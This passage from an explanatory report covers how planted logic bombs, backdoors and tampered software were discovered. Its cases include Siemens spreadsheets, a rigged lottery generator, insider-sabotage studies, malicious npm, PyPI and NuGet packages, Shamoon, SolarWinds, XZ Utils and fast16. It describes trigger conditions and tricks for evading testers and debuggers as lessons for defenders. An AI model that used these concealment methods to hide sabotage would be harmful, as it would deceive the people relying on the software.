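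Kovacs's *Former Siemens Contractor Sentenced to Prison for Planting Logic Bombs* relays an account by the legal news service Law360 of how the code was found. The programs were spreadsheets that Siemens used to manage orders, and a password kept the staff out of the code. In May 2016 a spreadsheet failed while Tinley was out of town. He gave the staff the password so that they could fix it themselves, and they found the logic bombs.

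Each bomb lay dormant until its set date, and neither account gives those dates. But Siemens may have seen the payloads' effects for up to two years without recognising them. Its record of the spreadsheets was far from clean, though staff had an ordinary explanation for the failures, since complicated spreadsheets do break. Tinley could always get them working again, and each repair made that explanation more convincing.

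Siemens might have discovered that the failures depended on the date by listing when they occurred, or by running the same clock test on a repaired spreadsheet. But date faults can be innocent, as the Y2K bug showed, and a careless programmer could have produced the same pattern. The failures alone were good evidence that the spreadsheets were unreliable, but weak evidence that anyone had made them so on purpose.

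The months without failures were even less useful as evidence. If Tinley's repairs only postponed the trigger date, which neither account confirms, a long period without failures after his visit showed only that he had chosen a distant date.

Tinley pleaded guilty in July 2019. He received six months in prison, two years of supervised release and a fine of $7,500.

### Eddie Tipton's lottery draws

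Siemens knew that its software was going wrong, but Eddie Tipton's code produced winning lottery numbers on draw evenings, as it was supposed to. Tipton was the information-security director of the Multi-State Lottery Association, an Iowa non-profit that runs games such as Hot Lotto for about three dozen lotteries, and he also wrote the program that picked the numbers.

Forgrave describes the legitimate version of the program in *The man who cracked the lottery*. A Geiger counter measured radiation in the surrounding air, and the computer used the reading to get a long, unpredictable number called the seed. It then fed the seed to a standard algorithm, the Mersenne Twister, which turned it into the winning numbers. Such an algorithm always turns the same seed into the same numbers, so the fairness of the draw depends on nobody knowing the seed.

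Tipton changed where the seed came from but not the algorithm. His added code checked whether the draw was on a Wednesday or Saturday evening and whether the date was 27 May, 23 November or 29 December. If both conditions were met, the program bypassed the Geiger counter and used a seed that limited the result to a small set of combinations he could work out in advance. A Hot Lotto player at the time picked five numbers out of 39 and one out of 19, which allows 575,757 × 19 = 10,939,383 combinations. Forgrave reports that only a few hundred were possible on the rigged evenings.

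The code also required the date to be a Wednesday or a Saturday, and in every non-leap year from 2005 to 2011, exactly one of the three dates was. A game with two draws a week holds about 104 a year, so the program produced about 103 normal draws for every rigged one.

Leap years may have shifted the trigger dates by a day. In *Class Action Petition at Law and Jury Demand* (Iowa District Court for Polk County, 2017), ticket buyer Dale Culler alleged that a Wisconsin draw on 22 November 2008 was rigged. That date was the 327th day of a leap year, and 23 November is the 327th day of an ordinary year, so the code may have counted days from 1 January. However, the petition consists of allegations, and it also includes 27 May 2008, a Tuesday, which does not fit the trigger.

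Before a rigged draw, Tipton would work in his office late at night. He set a test computer to the date and time of the draw, ran the program over and over, and wrote down each combination it produced. He gave the list for the Colorado draw of 23 November 2005 to his brother Tommy and told him to play every combination on it. Tommy won $568,990.

Anyone else who ran the same test would have caught him. If a rigged evening had 300 possible combinations, all equally likely, 50 runs with the clock set to that evening would have had about a 99 per cent chance of producing at least one combination twice. With an unrigged generator, the chance is about 1 in 9,000. Even 50,000 runs with the clock set to any other date would have looked random.

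The actual results helped little because they accumulated slowly. At one rigged draw a year, seven years of results for a single game would have had only about a 7 per cent chance of containing a repeat, even if every rigged draw had come from the same 300 combinations. Each rigged result also looked unremarkable by itself. The numbers on 29 December 2010, for example, were 3, 12, 16, 26 and 33, with 11 as the sixth.

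### The unclaimed ticket and the Wisconsin machine

The winning ticket that December evening was worth $16.5 million. A man in a hood had bought it six days earlier at a convenience store in Des Moines. For most of a year nobody claimed it, despite the Iowa Lottery's repeated reminders. Then Philip Johnston, a Quebec lawyer, phoned with the correct serial number. He said he had bought the ticket, but the clothes he described did not match the store's video. In a later call he said he was helping a client who wanted to remain anonymous, but Iowa's rules did not allow anonymous claims.

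Less than two hours before the deadline, a law firm presented the ticket on behalf of a trust. The trust's beneficiary was a company in Belize whose president was Johnston. The firm would not say who had bought the ticket. It eventually withdrew the claim, and the lottery asked the state's attorney general to investigate.

The inquiry made almost no progress until October 2014, when investigators released the video and people who had worked with Tipton recognised his voice. The prosecutor, Rob Sand, still did not know how Tipton had done it. He told the jury that Tipton had probably used a thumb drive to put a self-deleting program on the draw computer six weeks beforehand. The jury convicted Tipton in July 2015. The ABA Journal's *Former lottery security chief and his brother, an ex-judge, charged with rigging* quotes his lawyer, Dean Stowers, complaining that there was "absolutely no evidence"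 of tampering with the computers. Stowers was wrong about his client, but his complaint about the computers had some merit, because Sand's theory turned out to be wrong.

Investigators found the proof on a computer that Wisconsin had kept intact in storage. By Sand's account in A&E's *The Hot Lotto Scandal* (2022), every other association computer from around 2010 that they located had been wiped when it went out of service. Sean McLinden, a forensic specialist working for the state, reconstructed Tipton's code from the Wisconsin machine, and in January 2016 Sand received a 21-line plain-language version of part of it. Fox News, citing an investigator's affidavit, reported that the program produced the same winning numbers when examiners reran the draws. That is much stronger evidence than a voice on a video, but it depended on a single office having kept its old equipment. When A&E asked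 Sand whether other lottery scams go undetected, he suggested there was no way to know.

According to Culler's petition, the lotteries used these generators from 2005 until about 2013. If so, no one found the code during the whole time the machines were in use, and McLinden discovered it more than ten years after the Colorado draw.

The Iowa Supreme Court threw out Tipton's 2015 conviction in June 2017 because the state had run out of time to prosecute (Laird, 2017, *Supreme Court's lottery ruling a lesson for Iowa law enforcement*). He still pleaded guilty that month to a wider charge covering the other draws, and in August a judge sentenced him to up to 25 years. In a lawsuit filed in 2020, he claimed that he had pleaded guilty under pressure to crimes he had not committed.

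### Whether the outside review missed Tipton's code

A lottery security firm had reviewed and approved the Wisconsin generator. If Tipton's malicious code was already in it, professional reviewers missed it, which would be a serious reason to doubt reviews of this kind.

The available evidence suggests that the extra code was added after the firm had verified the machine. Fox News reported this order of events, citing the affidavit by the Iowa investigator Don Smith, and the ABA Journal gave the same account. Neither explains how the examiners dated the code. In *Hacking Lottery Machines*, Schneier (2016) took a similarly worded report to mean that the software would misbehave only after the audit, so it might have passed the audit with the code already inside. One of his readers replied that the sentence was ambiguous and that Tipton had more likely added the code after the audit.

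Smith's sworn statement is the most direct evidence, and it indicates that the code was probably absent when the firm looked, but the question is not settled. Forgrave's later article describes the code that McLinden found on the stored machine in 2016. Forgrave writes that it "hadn't been hidden" and that finding it took only knowing what to look for. This would support Schneier if the reviewers had the same file, but they may not have. Tipton said in court that he had written software containing the code, but that does not establish whether he wrote it before or after the review.

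In Smith's account, the reviewers did nothing wrong, and the mistake was to keep trusting their approval after the program had changed. The association could have prevented this easily. Software can reduce a whole file to a short fingerprint, a number that will almost certainly change if anyone alters a single character. Comparing the fingerprint of the program in use with that of the approved one would have exposed Tipton's addition on any day of the year, without anyone having to guess the dates when it was active. Comparing file sizes would probably not have been enough, because he had added so little. If Smith is wrong and the code was already in the approved program, the fingerprints would have matched, making the lotteries more confident in a rigged machine.

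### Doing on purpose what happened by luck

At Medco, Fannie Mae and General Dynamics, someone found the malicious code while looking at a file for another reason. Performance records could not have revealed it, because no payload had run and the systems were working normally. A colleague could still find the code by reading the file, because a trigger only controls when code runs.

An employer can arrange for such reading. Schneier noted that Fannie Mae evidently had no process for a second person to check each server change, and he was sure that one would be prohibitively expensive. He may be right about checking every change on 4,000 machines. But Nye said only ten to twenty people had access to the production server, and comparing one morning's script with the previous day's copy would have shown Makwana's lines at once, despite the blank page. Someone would still have had to look at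 the comparison and ask what the lines were for.

The code was found in five days at Fannie Mae and in at most ten weeks at General Dynamics. This speed is not reassuring, because code that nobody happens to open in time either goes off or never enters the record.

Tinley's bombs were discovered when somebody else had to do his job. Schneier mentions that banks make key employees take their two weeks' holiday all at once so that their replacements have a chance to uncover any fraud. This works well against a scheme that needs regular attention from its author, as Tinley's did. It would have been much less effective against Tipton, who was often on holiday when his code ran. With a trigger like Davis Lu's, which fired if his account was no longer active, suspending an employee's access during his holiday would set off the payload.

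In Tipton's case, suspicion came from outside the software. All six of the big payouts that investigators linked to him came from draws on 23 November or 29 December, according to the ABA Journal. Those dates would hardly have stood out in the full list of jackpots over the years. They look like an obvious pattern afterwards because investigators had already picked out those six for the winners' connections to Tipton. The police had even looked at one of the winners in 2006, when a tipster reported that Tommy Tipton had $500,000 in consecutively numbered banknotes. Tommy explained that a friend had claimed a lottery prize for him so that his wife would not find out, and the people questioning him did not know that his brother had built the computer that drew the numbers.

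The scheme came to light because Iowa insisted on knowing who had bought a ticket. The Gazette reports that other states paid out nearly $3 million on rigged draws and that only Iowa was suspicious enough to withhold the money. If Tipton had sent a friend to buy the ticket, and the friend had claimed the prize in his own name, Iowa would probably have paid too.

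## Studies of many insider and software tampering cases

Each court case describes a single incident of planted code. Researchers have studied how such code is usually found by pooling dozens of sabotage cases, and thousands of malicious packages from the public repositories where programmers download ready-made components.

### The Secret Service and CERT study

In *Insider Threat Study*, Keeney, Cappelli and colleagues (2005) examined 49 incidents from 1996 to 2002 for the US Secret Service and CERT, a computer-security centre at Carnegie Mellon University. In each, an insider at an American organisation in a critical sector, such as banking or telecommunications, set out mainly to sabotage the organisation or harm a particular person.

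The researchers found the cases in news reports, court databases and the Secret Service's own investigations, so they were unlikely to hear of sabotage that an employer had dealt with privately. They used case files and interviews with 25 companies and 39 law-enforcement or prosecuting agencies to trace each case back from the first harm to the moment when the insider had the idea.

The study includes no count of logic bombs. Thirty-nine per cent of the insiders used at least one relatively sophisticated method, such as a script, a program or flooding a network with traffic, so logic bombs probably featured in at most 19 of the 49 cases. The case summaries mention only about five. Many of the other insiders logged in with a password that still worked and deleted things, which involves no dormant period. The percentages describe sabotage in general and may not hold for logic bombs.

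Sixty-two per cent of the insiders planned the harm in advance. In 27 per cent of cases they made technical preparations, such as testing a logic bomb, sabotaging backups or installing a backdoor.

The table shows how the incidents were discovered and who noticed them. The categories overlap, partly because several people often noticed the same incident.

| How the incident came to light, or who noticed it | Share of incidents |
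|---|---|
| Irregularity in the data or system | 63% |
| System failure | 42% |
| Both an irregularity and a failure | 10% |
| Non-technical means, such as a co-worker's observation | 13% |
| Anyone outside the security staff | 71% |
| Customers | 24% |
| Supervisors | 20% |
| Other non-security personnel | 51% |
| IT security staff or system administrators | 22% |
| Staff responsible for information systems or data | 7% |

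Of the incidents, 95 per cent came to light at least partly because data looked wrong or a system failed (the first two rows added together, minus the third). Customers noticed slightly more of them than IT security staff and system administrators did.

That 95 per cent figure is partly a result of the method. Researchers who start from the first harm will mostly find that somebody noticed harm, and a bomb that a colleague quietly deleted would rarely reach a court or a newspaper. The study does include one logic bomb that never went off, because the man who planted it pointed it out. He had forged a log entry to show that his supervisor had downloaded the bomb, and he used the bomb and the log entry as evidence that the supervisor had crashed the network.

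People who noticed the damage did not always find the cause. At one company, a time bomb deleted all the files on three servers, and an outside consultant's team needed five days to recover them. Two days later, the servers lost their files again. The consultants did not find the destructive script, which was set to run at 3 a.m. every Wednesday, until their second visit.

### Insiders who altered programs

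In *Spotlight On*, Cappelli, Caron and colleagues (2008) identified 15 insiders who had used programming techniques, among more than 200 cases in CERT's files. Only two worked as programmers. Five were system administrators, and the rest included students, consultants and a salesman, so an employer that reviewed only its programmers' work would have missed most of them.

The report lists six of the 15 as having used logic bombs, but its case summaries seem to describe seven. At least five of the seven did damage. Yung-Hsun Lin's did not, and it is unclear from the remaining summary whether the code ever ran.

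In one of these cases, a programmer added two lines to his employer's main product, a communications interface, that would insert the letter "i" at random into customers' data when triggered. The bomb went off five months after he left the company, according to Cappelli and colleagues, or more than six months after, according to Keeney and colleagues. He had submitted the change to the version-control system from his boss's computer, under his boss's username. Anyone who compared versions of the code during those months could have seen the two lines, but the log would have listed his boss as the person who added them.

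Cappelli and colleagues conclude that change controls might have exposed the insider's alterations in all 15 cases before the malicious code went live. Some of the employers already had tools that logged every change, but either the tools let one person release software without a second person's approval or nobody checked the logs.

The people who made this judgement already knew which lines were harmful, and a busy reviewer might have approved some of those lines. In *The “Big Picture” of Insider IT Sabotage Across U.S. Critical Infrastructures*, Moore, Cappelli and Trzeciak (2008) admit that they learned much more about what organisations should not do than about what they should. They re-analysed the 30 of the 49 sabotage cases that had the fullest files, and in 93 per cent of them the insider exploited weak access controls. In some cases, those weak controls allowed him to release code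 into live systems without anyone verifying it.

Comparing versions of a program can reveal tampering that a search for suspicious code would miss. In one case, an IT manager at a state agency disabled a single line that notified the security office whenever someone used a certain function, then committed fraud for more than two years. A search for harmful instructions would have found none, because he had only disabled a legitimate one, but a comparison with the previous version would have shown the change. The security office had no alerts on record because he had disabled the notification.

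Keeney and colleagues recommend keeping a trusted copy of each machine's configuration, periodically comparing the machine with that copy, and having someone examine every unexpected difference. They add that this is not foolproof. Cappelli and colleagues also recommend that independent testers rerun the standard tests before each release. Rerunning the tests would catch many careless changes, but probably few logic bombs.

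### Malicious packages in public repositories

In *Backstabber's Knife Collection*, Ohm, Plate and colleagues (2020) identified 469 malicious packages from npm, PyPI and RubyGems, the package repositories for JavaScript, Python and Ruby. They could obtain the code of only 174, because repositories usually delete such packages after disclosure. The 174 dated from November 2015 to November 2019.

The time from upload to public report averaged 209 days per package, but the median was only 67 because a minority of the packages stayed up much longer. The longest-lived was available for 1,216 days, more than three years.

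A malicious package can be online for a long time without being dormant. Fifty-six per cent of the packages started their malicious routine during installation, so many were probably doing harm from the first day without anyone noticing. One Python package, jeilyfish, contained code to fetch a script that stole login keys from Windows machines. It stayed online for a year and was discovered only after a second package appeared that relied on it.

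Ohm and colleagues also found that 41 per cent of the packages checked for a condition before going further, but some of these only checked which operating system they were on, so not all were logic bombs. Others, such as flatmap-stream, were much closer to one. That package encrypted its payload and used the description of one target package as the key, so the malicious code could run only inside that target. It spread through event-stream, which programmers downloaded about 1.5 million times a week, but almost none of those downloads could have revealed what the payload did.

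The study does not compare how long conditional and unconditional packages survived, which would be the most useful figure here. Because 157 of the 174 packages belonged to 21 clusters with shared code or dependencies, the percentages may reflect the habits of a fairly small number of attackers.

Newer collections are far larger. *Cutting the Gordian Knot* (2026) uses 9,552 malicious packages from PyPI alone, where Ohm and colleagues had 28. In *Unveiling Malicious Logic* (2025), Ryan, Ifti and colleagues randomly sampled 370 packages from another large PyPI collection and labelled the malicious statements in each, which took 75 to 120 minutes per package. Of their 2,962 labels, 70 marked a conditional trigger for the payload, so at most 70 of the 370 packages (19 per cent) had one.

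Eighty-six per cent of the labels were in the script that runs when someone installs the package, so the typical known malicious package acts at once. Attackers may prefer this, but such packages are also the easiest to catch by installing them on a test machine and watching what they do.

Malicious packages can still go undetected for years. *CHASE* (2026) mentions one that stole credentials for Amazon's cloud service. It stayed on PyPI undetected from March 2021 to November 2024, longer than any package in the 2020 study, and people downloaded it 37,100 times in that time.

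Some researchers now scan every new upload rather than wait for complaints. *MalGuard* (2025) describes a scan of 64,348 packages uploaded to PyPI over about five weeks, in which reviewers confirmed 113 as malicious, or about one in 570. *One Detector Fits All* (2025) reports an average of 2.48 malicious packages a day in a 37-day scan of 91,949 packages, or about one in 1,000. Unlike the insider studies, these scans have a known total from which to calculate a rate. But the *MalGuard* reviewers checked only the packages their tool had flagged, so a logic bomb hidden well enough to escape the tool would have counted as clean. The rates are minimums, and they cover all malicious packages, not just those with logic bombs.

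### Code that never enters the record

Suppose insiders plant 100 logic bombs. Sixty go off, and colleagues find 10 of the other 40 before they go off. The record then contains 70 cases, of which 60, or 86 per cent, went off, while the true share is 60 per cent. Someone reading the record would also conclude that few bombs stay dormant for long, although 30 of them are still in place.

The record of 70 cases would look the same even if insiders had planted 1,000 bombs and 930 were still in place. Studies of discovered cases therefore cannot give the rate of dormant code, however careful the analysis.

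Studies of known cases cannot give the true average dormant period of logic bombs either. Suppose that of 100 bombs, 60 went off after three months each, colleagues found 10 after two months, and 30 are still undiscovered after five years. The average dormant period in the record is (60 × 3 + 10 × 2) / 70, or just under three months. The average for all 100 is (200 + 30 × 60) / 100 = 20 months, and it is still rising. In a medical trial, researchers know how many patients are still alive at the end and can allow for them, but nobody has a list of the undiscovered bombs. Claycomb, Huth and colleagues (2013), in *Identifying indicators of insider threats*, measured the time between key events in real sabotage cases, but they could only measure cases that had been discovered.

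People do not always recognise a bomb that goes off, although the example assumes they do. Siemens saw the effects of David Tinley's bombs for up to two years and called him in to fix the problems.

Many known incidents are missing from CERT's collection too. *A Risk Mitigation Model* (Cappelli, Moore and Shaw, 2006) cites a survey in which 55 per cent of 434 respondents, or about 239, had experienced some kind of insider incident. *Common Sense Guide to Prevention and Detection of Insider Threats* (Cappelli, Moore and colleagues, 2009) reports that CERT's entire collection held about 250 cases by January 2009, and that about 60 of those were still in court or too poorly documented to analyse.

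Researchers who build detection tools can add to the problem because they need examples of harmless packages and often get them by assuming that popular packages are clean. *MOLOT System Card* (2026) treats the most-downloaded packages as clean by default two months after their release. *Cutting the Gordian Knot* and *How Effective Are NPM Malicious Package Detectors?* (2026) both argue that a large user base would find malware quickly, and they check their harmless examples against databases of known malicious packages.

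Assuming that popular packages are harmless is reasonable for malware that acts at once. Half of the malicious packages that Ohm and colleagues measured stayed available for 67 days or more, but most of those were imitations with misspelt names rather than popular packages. The assumption is much weaker for a logic bomb, because most users may never trigger it. A popular package containing one would be labelled harmless in the data. A tool trained on that data would learn to accept similar code, and researchers would count any alarm it did raise as false.

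### Discovery routes and warning signs

The percentages in these studies are unreliable because undiscovered cases are missing, but the studies still show how the known cases were found. People often learned of sabotage when data looked wrong or a system failed, and the person who noticed was often a customer or an ordinary employee. Less often, someone read the code before it ran, usually for a reason other than looking for sabotage. Undiscovered cases can't add to this list of routes to discovery, but if they came to light, they would probably change the proportions a good deal.

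Many of the warning signs came from people. According to Keeney and colleagues, 80 per cent of the insiders had already drawn attention for behaviour such as lateness, arguments or poor work. In 31 per cent of the cases someone else, most often a co-worker, knew something about the insider's plans or activities. One dismissed network manager told a former colleague by phone that he had backdoors and would use them to take down the company's network, which he then did. The colleague told no one until a conference call with the researchers, when the company's vice president of information services first heard about it.

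Employers noticed fewer warning signs on their computers. In 60 per cent of cases the insider used a compromised account, and in 92 per cent of those nobody had noticed suspicious activity on the account before the attack. But Moore and colleagues report that 87 per cent of the insiders in their 30 cases had taken technical steps that the employer failed to detect, such as downloading hacking tools, skipping backups or setting up secret accounts. A manager who checked only whether the system was running well would have missed these steps.

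Managers cannot use these findings to identify a saboteur in advance. The warning signs in these studies include poor hygiene and breaches of the dress code, and the researchers had no comparison group of employees who behaved the same way but sabotaged nothing. If one person in a firm of 10,000 is planning sabotage and a tenth of the staff are sometimes late or quarrelsome, a manager who investigates everyone in that tenth will question about 1,000 innocent people. Moore and colleagues say that findings from comparing such cases cannot be generalised with any confidence.

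Users of a public repository rarely have even these signs, because they never meet the author. Ryan and colleagues did mark 222 instances of a suspicious author identity, the fourth most common of their 47 labels. But an attacker can also take over a package that already has a good reputation. The alleged attacker in the event-stream case gained control of the package by asking the original developer to let him maintain it, and he inherited the trust that the developer had earned.

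## Malware and tampered products that waited for a date or condition

The alleged attacker in the event-stream case was an outsider who took over a product people already trusted. Other outsiders have written malware that doesn't depend on trust to spread, and a few manufacturers have built hidden conditions into their own machines, or been accused of doing so. Analysts can often get a copy of such code and read its trigger directly, but they usually learn much less about who wrote it.

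### Long silence and short waits: CIH, South Korea and Shamoon

Chen Ing-hau, a student in Taiwan, wrote the CIH virus in 1998. It copied itself from program to program on Windows computers and did no deliberate damage until 26 April, when it overwrote the hard drive and the BIOS, the built-in software a computer needs to start. According to the antivirus company Trend Micro, the virus put its code into unused space inside the programs it infected, so an infected file could work normally and stay the same size.

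TechTarget's *Chernobyl virus* reports that the virus, also called CIH, was detected in 1998 and first ran its payload on 26 April 1999. Antivirus companies therefore knew about it for months before it destroyed anything, and owners with up-to-date antivirus software could have removed it. Many owners had no antivirus software and no reason to get any while their computers worked. In March 1999, several thousand IBM Aptiva computers reached buyers with the virus already on them, about a month before the payload ran.

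The long dormant period made the damage worse because it gave CIH most of a year to spread. A virus that wrecked each computer on arrival would have had little time to spread from it. The total damage is uncertain. Tom's Hardware's *Chernobyl virus turned 27 today, and it could brick your PC* (2026) gives estimates of 60 million infected computers and $40 million in damage, or about 67 cents per infected computer. South African History Online's *26 April 1999* puts the damage in Korea alone at over $250 million.

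In the attack on South Korea on 20 March 2013, three broadcasters and six financial institutions reported incidents at about 2 p.m., according to Dell SecureWorks' *Wiper Malware Threat Analysis*. The malware erased the part of the disk that a computer reads first when it starts, as well as files. US-CERT's *South Korean Malware Attack* (2013) warns that reports on the code were inconsistent, but lists a hard-coded date and time among the features that several organisations had found. Dark Reading's *South Korea Attackers Set Time Bomb For Data-Destroying Malware* (2013) gives the hard-coded time as 2 p.m.

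The malware probably waited less than an hour. The presumed installer was compiled, according to its timestamp, at 04:07 on the day of the attack. If that is universal time, as is usual, it corresponds to 1:07 p.m. in Seoul, 53 minutes before the attack. An author can fake a compilation time, but it is hard to see why anyone would have faked this one.

An hour was too short for anyone to build up much confidence in those computers. The delay let the malware reach many machines and then destroy them together, before staff at the first bank could warn anyone else. Roger Duronio gained the same advantage at UBS, although he planted his code at least ten days ahead.

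The attackers may have been inside the Korean networks before the wiper was installed. Dark Reading mentions a spearphishing e-mail, written to deceive a particular recipient, as a possible way in. *Tracing the Lineage of DarkSeoul* (2016) connects the malware to a continuing North Korean campaign of espionage and attack. If the attackers did get in first, an early search for the wiper would have found nothing, even though the networks were already compromised.

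Shamoon, the malware associated with the August 2012 attack on the Saudi oil company Aramco, also seems to have waited only a short time. CCDCOE's *Shamoon (2012)*, a case summary from a cyber-defence centre in Estonia, attributes its release on 15 August to an insider with privileged access. A group called the Cutting Sword of Justice claimed responsibility. US intelligence officials blamed Iran but offered no specific evidence.

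eWeek's *Researchers Say Shamoon Possibly Linked to Attack on Saudi Oil Company* quotes the group's claim that it had sent a virus to destroy 30,000 computers. In Securelist's *Shamoon The Wiper*, analysts at the antivirus company Kaspersky found that the date and time in the code matched the group's announcement exactly, though they could not yet confirm that Shamoon was the program used at Aramco. If it was, and the insider released it on the day it was due to run, it was dormant for hours at most. Antivirus companies had little chance to warn anyone. An earlier Kaspersky post, Securelist's *Shamoon the Wiper* (2012), counted two sightings among its users in 24 hours, both apparently by other researchers.

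Shamoon's date check mistakenly treated any month before August as earlier than August 2012, even in 2013 (Threatpost, 2012). A Korean sample that F-Secure analysed had a similar limitation, because its check left out the year. It calculated (month × 100 + day) × 100 + hour and tested whether the result was at least 32,015, which is 3 p.m. on 20 March. The condition would therefore have become false again every January.

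Such mistakes can defeat the clock test that exposed Timothy Lloyd's code. Suppose that in early August 2012 a tester had copied a computer infected with Shamoon. The payload would have run if she set the clock one month ahead, but not if she set it six months ahead, to February 2013. From the six-month test alone, she might reasonably have concluded that no time bomb was due in the next half-year.

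Later versions made the test even less reliable. Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, found that attackers could set the wiping date remotely in Shamoon's second version, so changing the clock cannot reveal a date they have not sent yet. A sample of the third version, which surfaced in December 2018, had a fixed date in 2017, according to Unit 42, so it would have started wiping as soon as someone ran it.

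### Two weeks of silence after a SolarWinds update

The Texas company SolarWinds sells Orion, a program that organisations use to monitor their networks. Intruders broke into the system SolarWinds used to build Orion and made it add a backdoor to the finished product. Unaware of this, SolarWinds digitally signed the altered updates and began distributing them in March 2020.

SolarWinds later found harmless changes in an Orion release from October 2019. Like Lloyd, the intruders seemed to have run a test first, in this case to see whether they could insert code unnoticed. The release worked properly, so it added several months to Orion's good record while the intruders learned that their method worked.

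After installation, the backdoor did nothing for about two weeks. It then checked the computer for certain security tools and, if it found none that would make it stop, contacted a server that the attackers controlled. Its messages resembled Orion's ordinary traffic. A cautious administrator who ran the update on a test network for a week before installing it everywhere would have seen Orion working perfectly. The wait was too short to build up a reputation, and the attackers did not need it to make every customer's machine act at once.

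Up to 18,000 customers installed an altered Orion update that contained a backdoor. US officials later counted about 100 companies and nine federal agencies that the attackers went on to compromise, fewer than one in a hundred of those customers. The attackers apparently made no further use of the backdoor at the rest. If Orion's users had been surveyed in the summer of 2020, thousands would have honestly reported that the update was fine.

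The security firm FireEye, one of the companies that the intruders did pursue, discovered the tampering. Its staff received an alert that someone had registered a second phone for logging in to an employee's account. They asked the employee, who knew nothing about it. FireEye's analysts traced the intrusion from the account to the Orion server, took the Orion software apart and found the backdoor. FireEye published its findings on 13 December, about eight and a half months after the first altered update.

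The intruders' actions inside FireEye's network triggered the alert. Orion had not malfunctioned and went on monitoring networks as before. By the time of the alert, the intruders had stolen the tools FireEye used to test its clients' defences. If they had only read files through the Orion server, FireEye might have taken much longer to notice them.

### XZ Utils and the extra half-second

XZ Utils is free compression software that many versions of Linux include. Lasse Collin maintained it as an unpaid hobby. On 29 October 2021, someone using the name Jia Tan sent the project a harmless patch, followed by others. *Timeline of the xz open source attack* (2024) describes how other accounts, probably fake, then pressed Collin to hand over some of the work. One complained that patches could wait for years, and another urged him to pass on the project when he mentioned his mental health. By the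 end of 2022 Jia Tan could change the code directly, and in March 2023 they published their first release.

Jia Tan added the hidden code on 23 February 2024 and released it in version 5.6.0 the next day. By then they had almost 28 months of useful work on record, and most of the early patches still look harmless. One possible warning appeared in another project, where the account's first known contribution, in 2021, replaced a function with a less secure one, according to a report quoted in Schneier on Security's *XZ Utils Backdoor*. Nobody noticed at the time. Collin, who was getting help he needed, could hardly have predicted the attack from Jia Tan's work on XZ.

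The backdoor targeted the SSH server, the program that lets administrators log in to a computer remotely. On some Linux systems, this program loads the XZ library indirectly. Ordinary logins could not have triggered the backdoor, which checked for a hidden command at the start of a connection. An attacker who sent one could run anything on the machine without logging in.

The code was also designed to run only under certain conditions. The build process added it only to packages in the Debian and Red Hat formats for one common type of processor. Freund (2024), in *backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise*, found that it became inactive in some debugging environments and that, at first, he could not reproduce the problem when he started the server by hand. He suspected that this was intended to make analysis harder.

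Andres Freund, who worked on the Postgres database and did not consider himself a security researcher, was making very fine performance measurements and wanted the computer to be otherwise idle. Strangers' failed attempts to log in were using a surprising amount of processor time. He traced this to the XZ library, then remembered an odd error a few weeks before from valgrind, a tool that checks how programs use memory. In a comment in LWN's *A backdoor in xz* (2024), he wrote that he had not noticed any delay when logging in, though people often say he did.

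He timed the logins only afterwards. A failed attempt took 0.299 seconds without the backdoor and 0.807 seconds with it. Most of the extra half-second came from the backdoor searching tables in memory for the function it would replace. It did this whether or not an attacker connected, so the delay appeared even on machines where the payload had never run.

Users of Red Hat's systems saw a symptom before Freund did. On 4 March, they began to report valgrind errors in the function where the backdoor started. Jia Tan published a supposed fix on 8 March as a distraction, and the next day changed the hidden files to stop the errors. The new release, 5.6.1, included both changes. Confusingly, version 5.6.0 also crashed on Gentoo, another Linux system, apparently because of an ordinary bug in a related feature.

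Anyone following the reports would have seen a project with minor early problems and a maintainer who fixed them quickly. Siemens had much the same impression of David Tinley. The day after Freund's disclosure, Mark W. (2024) asked readers of the valgrind mailing list to always investigate such errors. That is sensible advice, but people did investigate the errors in early March, and to find the malicious code they would also have had to doubt the maintainer's explanation.

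Reading the source code in the public repository would not have been enough either, because one essential piece of the attack was only in the downloadable release archive. Comparing the two would have shown the extra file, but release archives normally contain some files that the repository does not, so the difference alone would not have looked strange.

Freund discovered the backdoor on 28 March, 33 days after its release. It had reached openSUSE Tumbleweed, which is updated continuously, and some test versions of Linux, according to LWN's *Free software's not-so-eXZellent adventure*. No one is known to have used it. Freund thought the discovery had taken a lot of coincidences.

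### NuGet packages set for 2027 and 2028

In November 2025 the security company Socket reported nine malicious packages on NuGet, the public repository for programmers who use Microsoft's .NET. Someone using the name shanhai666 had published them in 2023 and 2024. The packages worked as described, and programmers had downloaded them about 9,500 times. Several contained database code that would become harmful on 8 August 2027 or 29 November 2028, depending on the package.

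Such a package would have no chance of shutting down the whole program before its date, but afterwards it would have a one in five chance of doing so each time the program queried its database. The chance of getting through ten queries would be 0.8¹⁰, or about 11 per cent, so a busy program would soon crash.

The random element would also have made the cause harder to find. A programmer who repeated the query that had just crashed the program would see it work four times out of five. She might well suspect the network or the database server, especially if the colleague who chose the package had left years before.

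One of the nine, Sharp7Extend, was for programs that communicate with industrial controllers, the small computers that run factory equipment. It could randomly shut down the program that used it straight away, rather than years later. After a delay of 30 to 90 minutes, most commands to write data to the controller would also silently fail. A short test of the connection could easily end before the write failures began.

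Socket found the packages by examining their code, about 21 months before the first of the two dates. This is the only method here that did not depend on something going wrong. It worked because someone was inspecting NuGet packages that were causing no problems, as automated scanning is meant to do.

### fast16 and the calculations that were almost right

In April 2026, SentinelLABS's *fast16* gave the first public account of a sabotage program from 2005 that altered the results of engineering calculations. SentinelLABS, the research arm of the security company SentinelOne, suspected that it targeted three software packages. Symantec's *Fast16* then confirmed one of these, LS-DYNA, and identified a further target, AUTODYN. Engineers use both to simulate events such as crashes and explosions.

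fast16 changed the simulation program in the computer's memory as Windows read it from the disk. The manufacturer's file on the disk stayed as it was. Comparing that file's fingerprint with the original, the check that would have exposed Eddie Tipton's lottery code, would therefore have found nothing wrong if someone had taken the disk to a clean computer to do it. An inspector would have had to notice the extra driver that fast16 had installed.

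The altered program still gave correct answers to most problems. In LS-DYNA, one form of the tampering began only if all of these conditions held:

- The user had chosen one of three mathematical models for high explosives.
- Certain values in the simulation had reached five times their starting level.
- The density of the material had reached 30 grams per cubic centimetre.

Uranium normally has a density of about 19. According to Symantec, it can reach 30 only under shock compression in an implosion device, a nuclear weapon that uses explosives to squeeze its core. Above a density of 30, the code reduced the calculated stresses, which represent the material's pressure, by a proportion that grew with density and would leave 1 per cent of the true value at 60. If the reduction was linear, about 90 per cent of the true value would remain at a density of 33 (1 − 0.99 × (33 − 30)/(60 − 30)).

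An engineer who checked the software's results for a thousand car crashes would have found them all accurate. Repeating an explosion simulation on a colleague's computer might not have exposed the error, because fast16 spread through the local network and would have produced the same error there. SentinelLABS points out that a calculation on a separate system would have defeated the sabotage. That system had to be outside the infected network.

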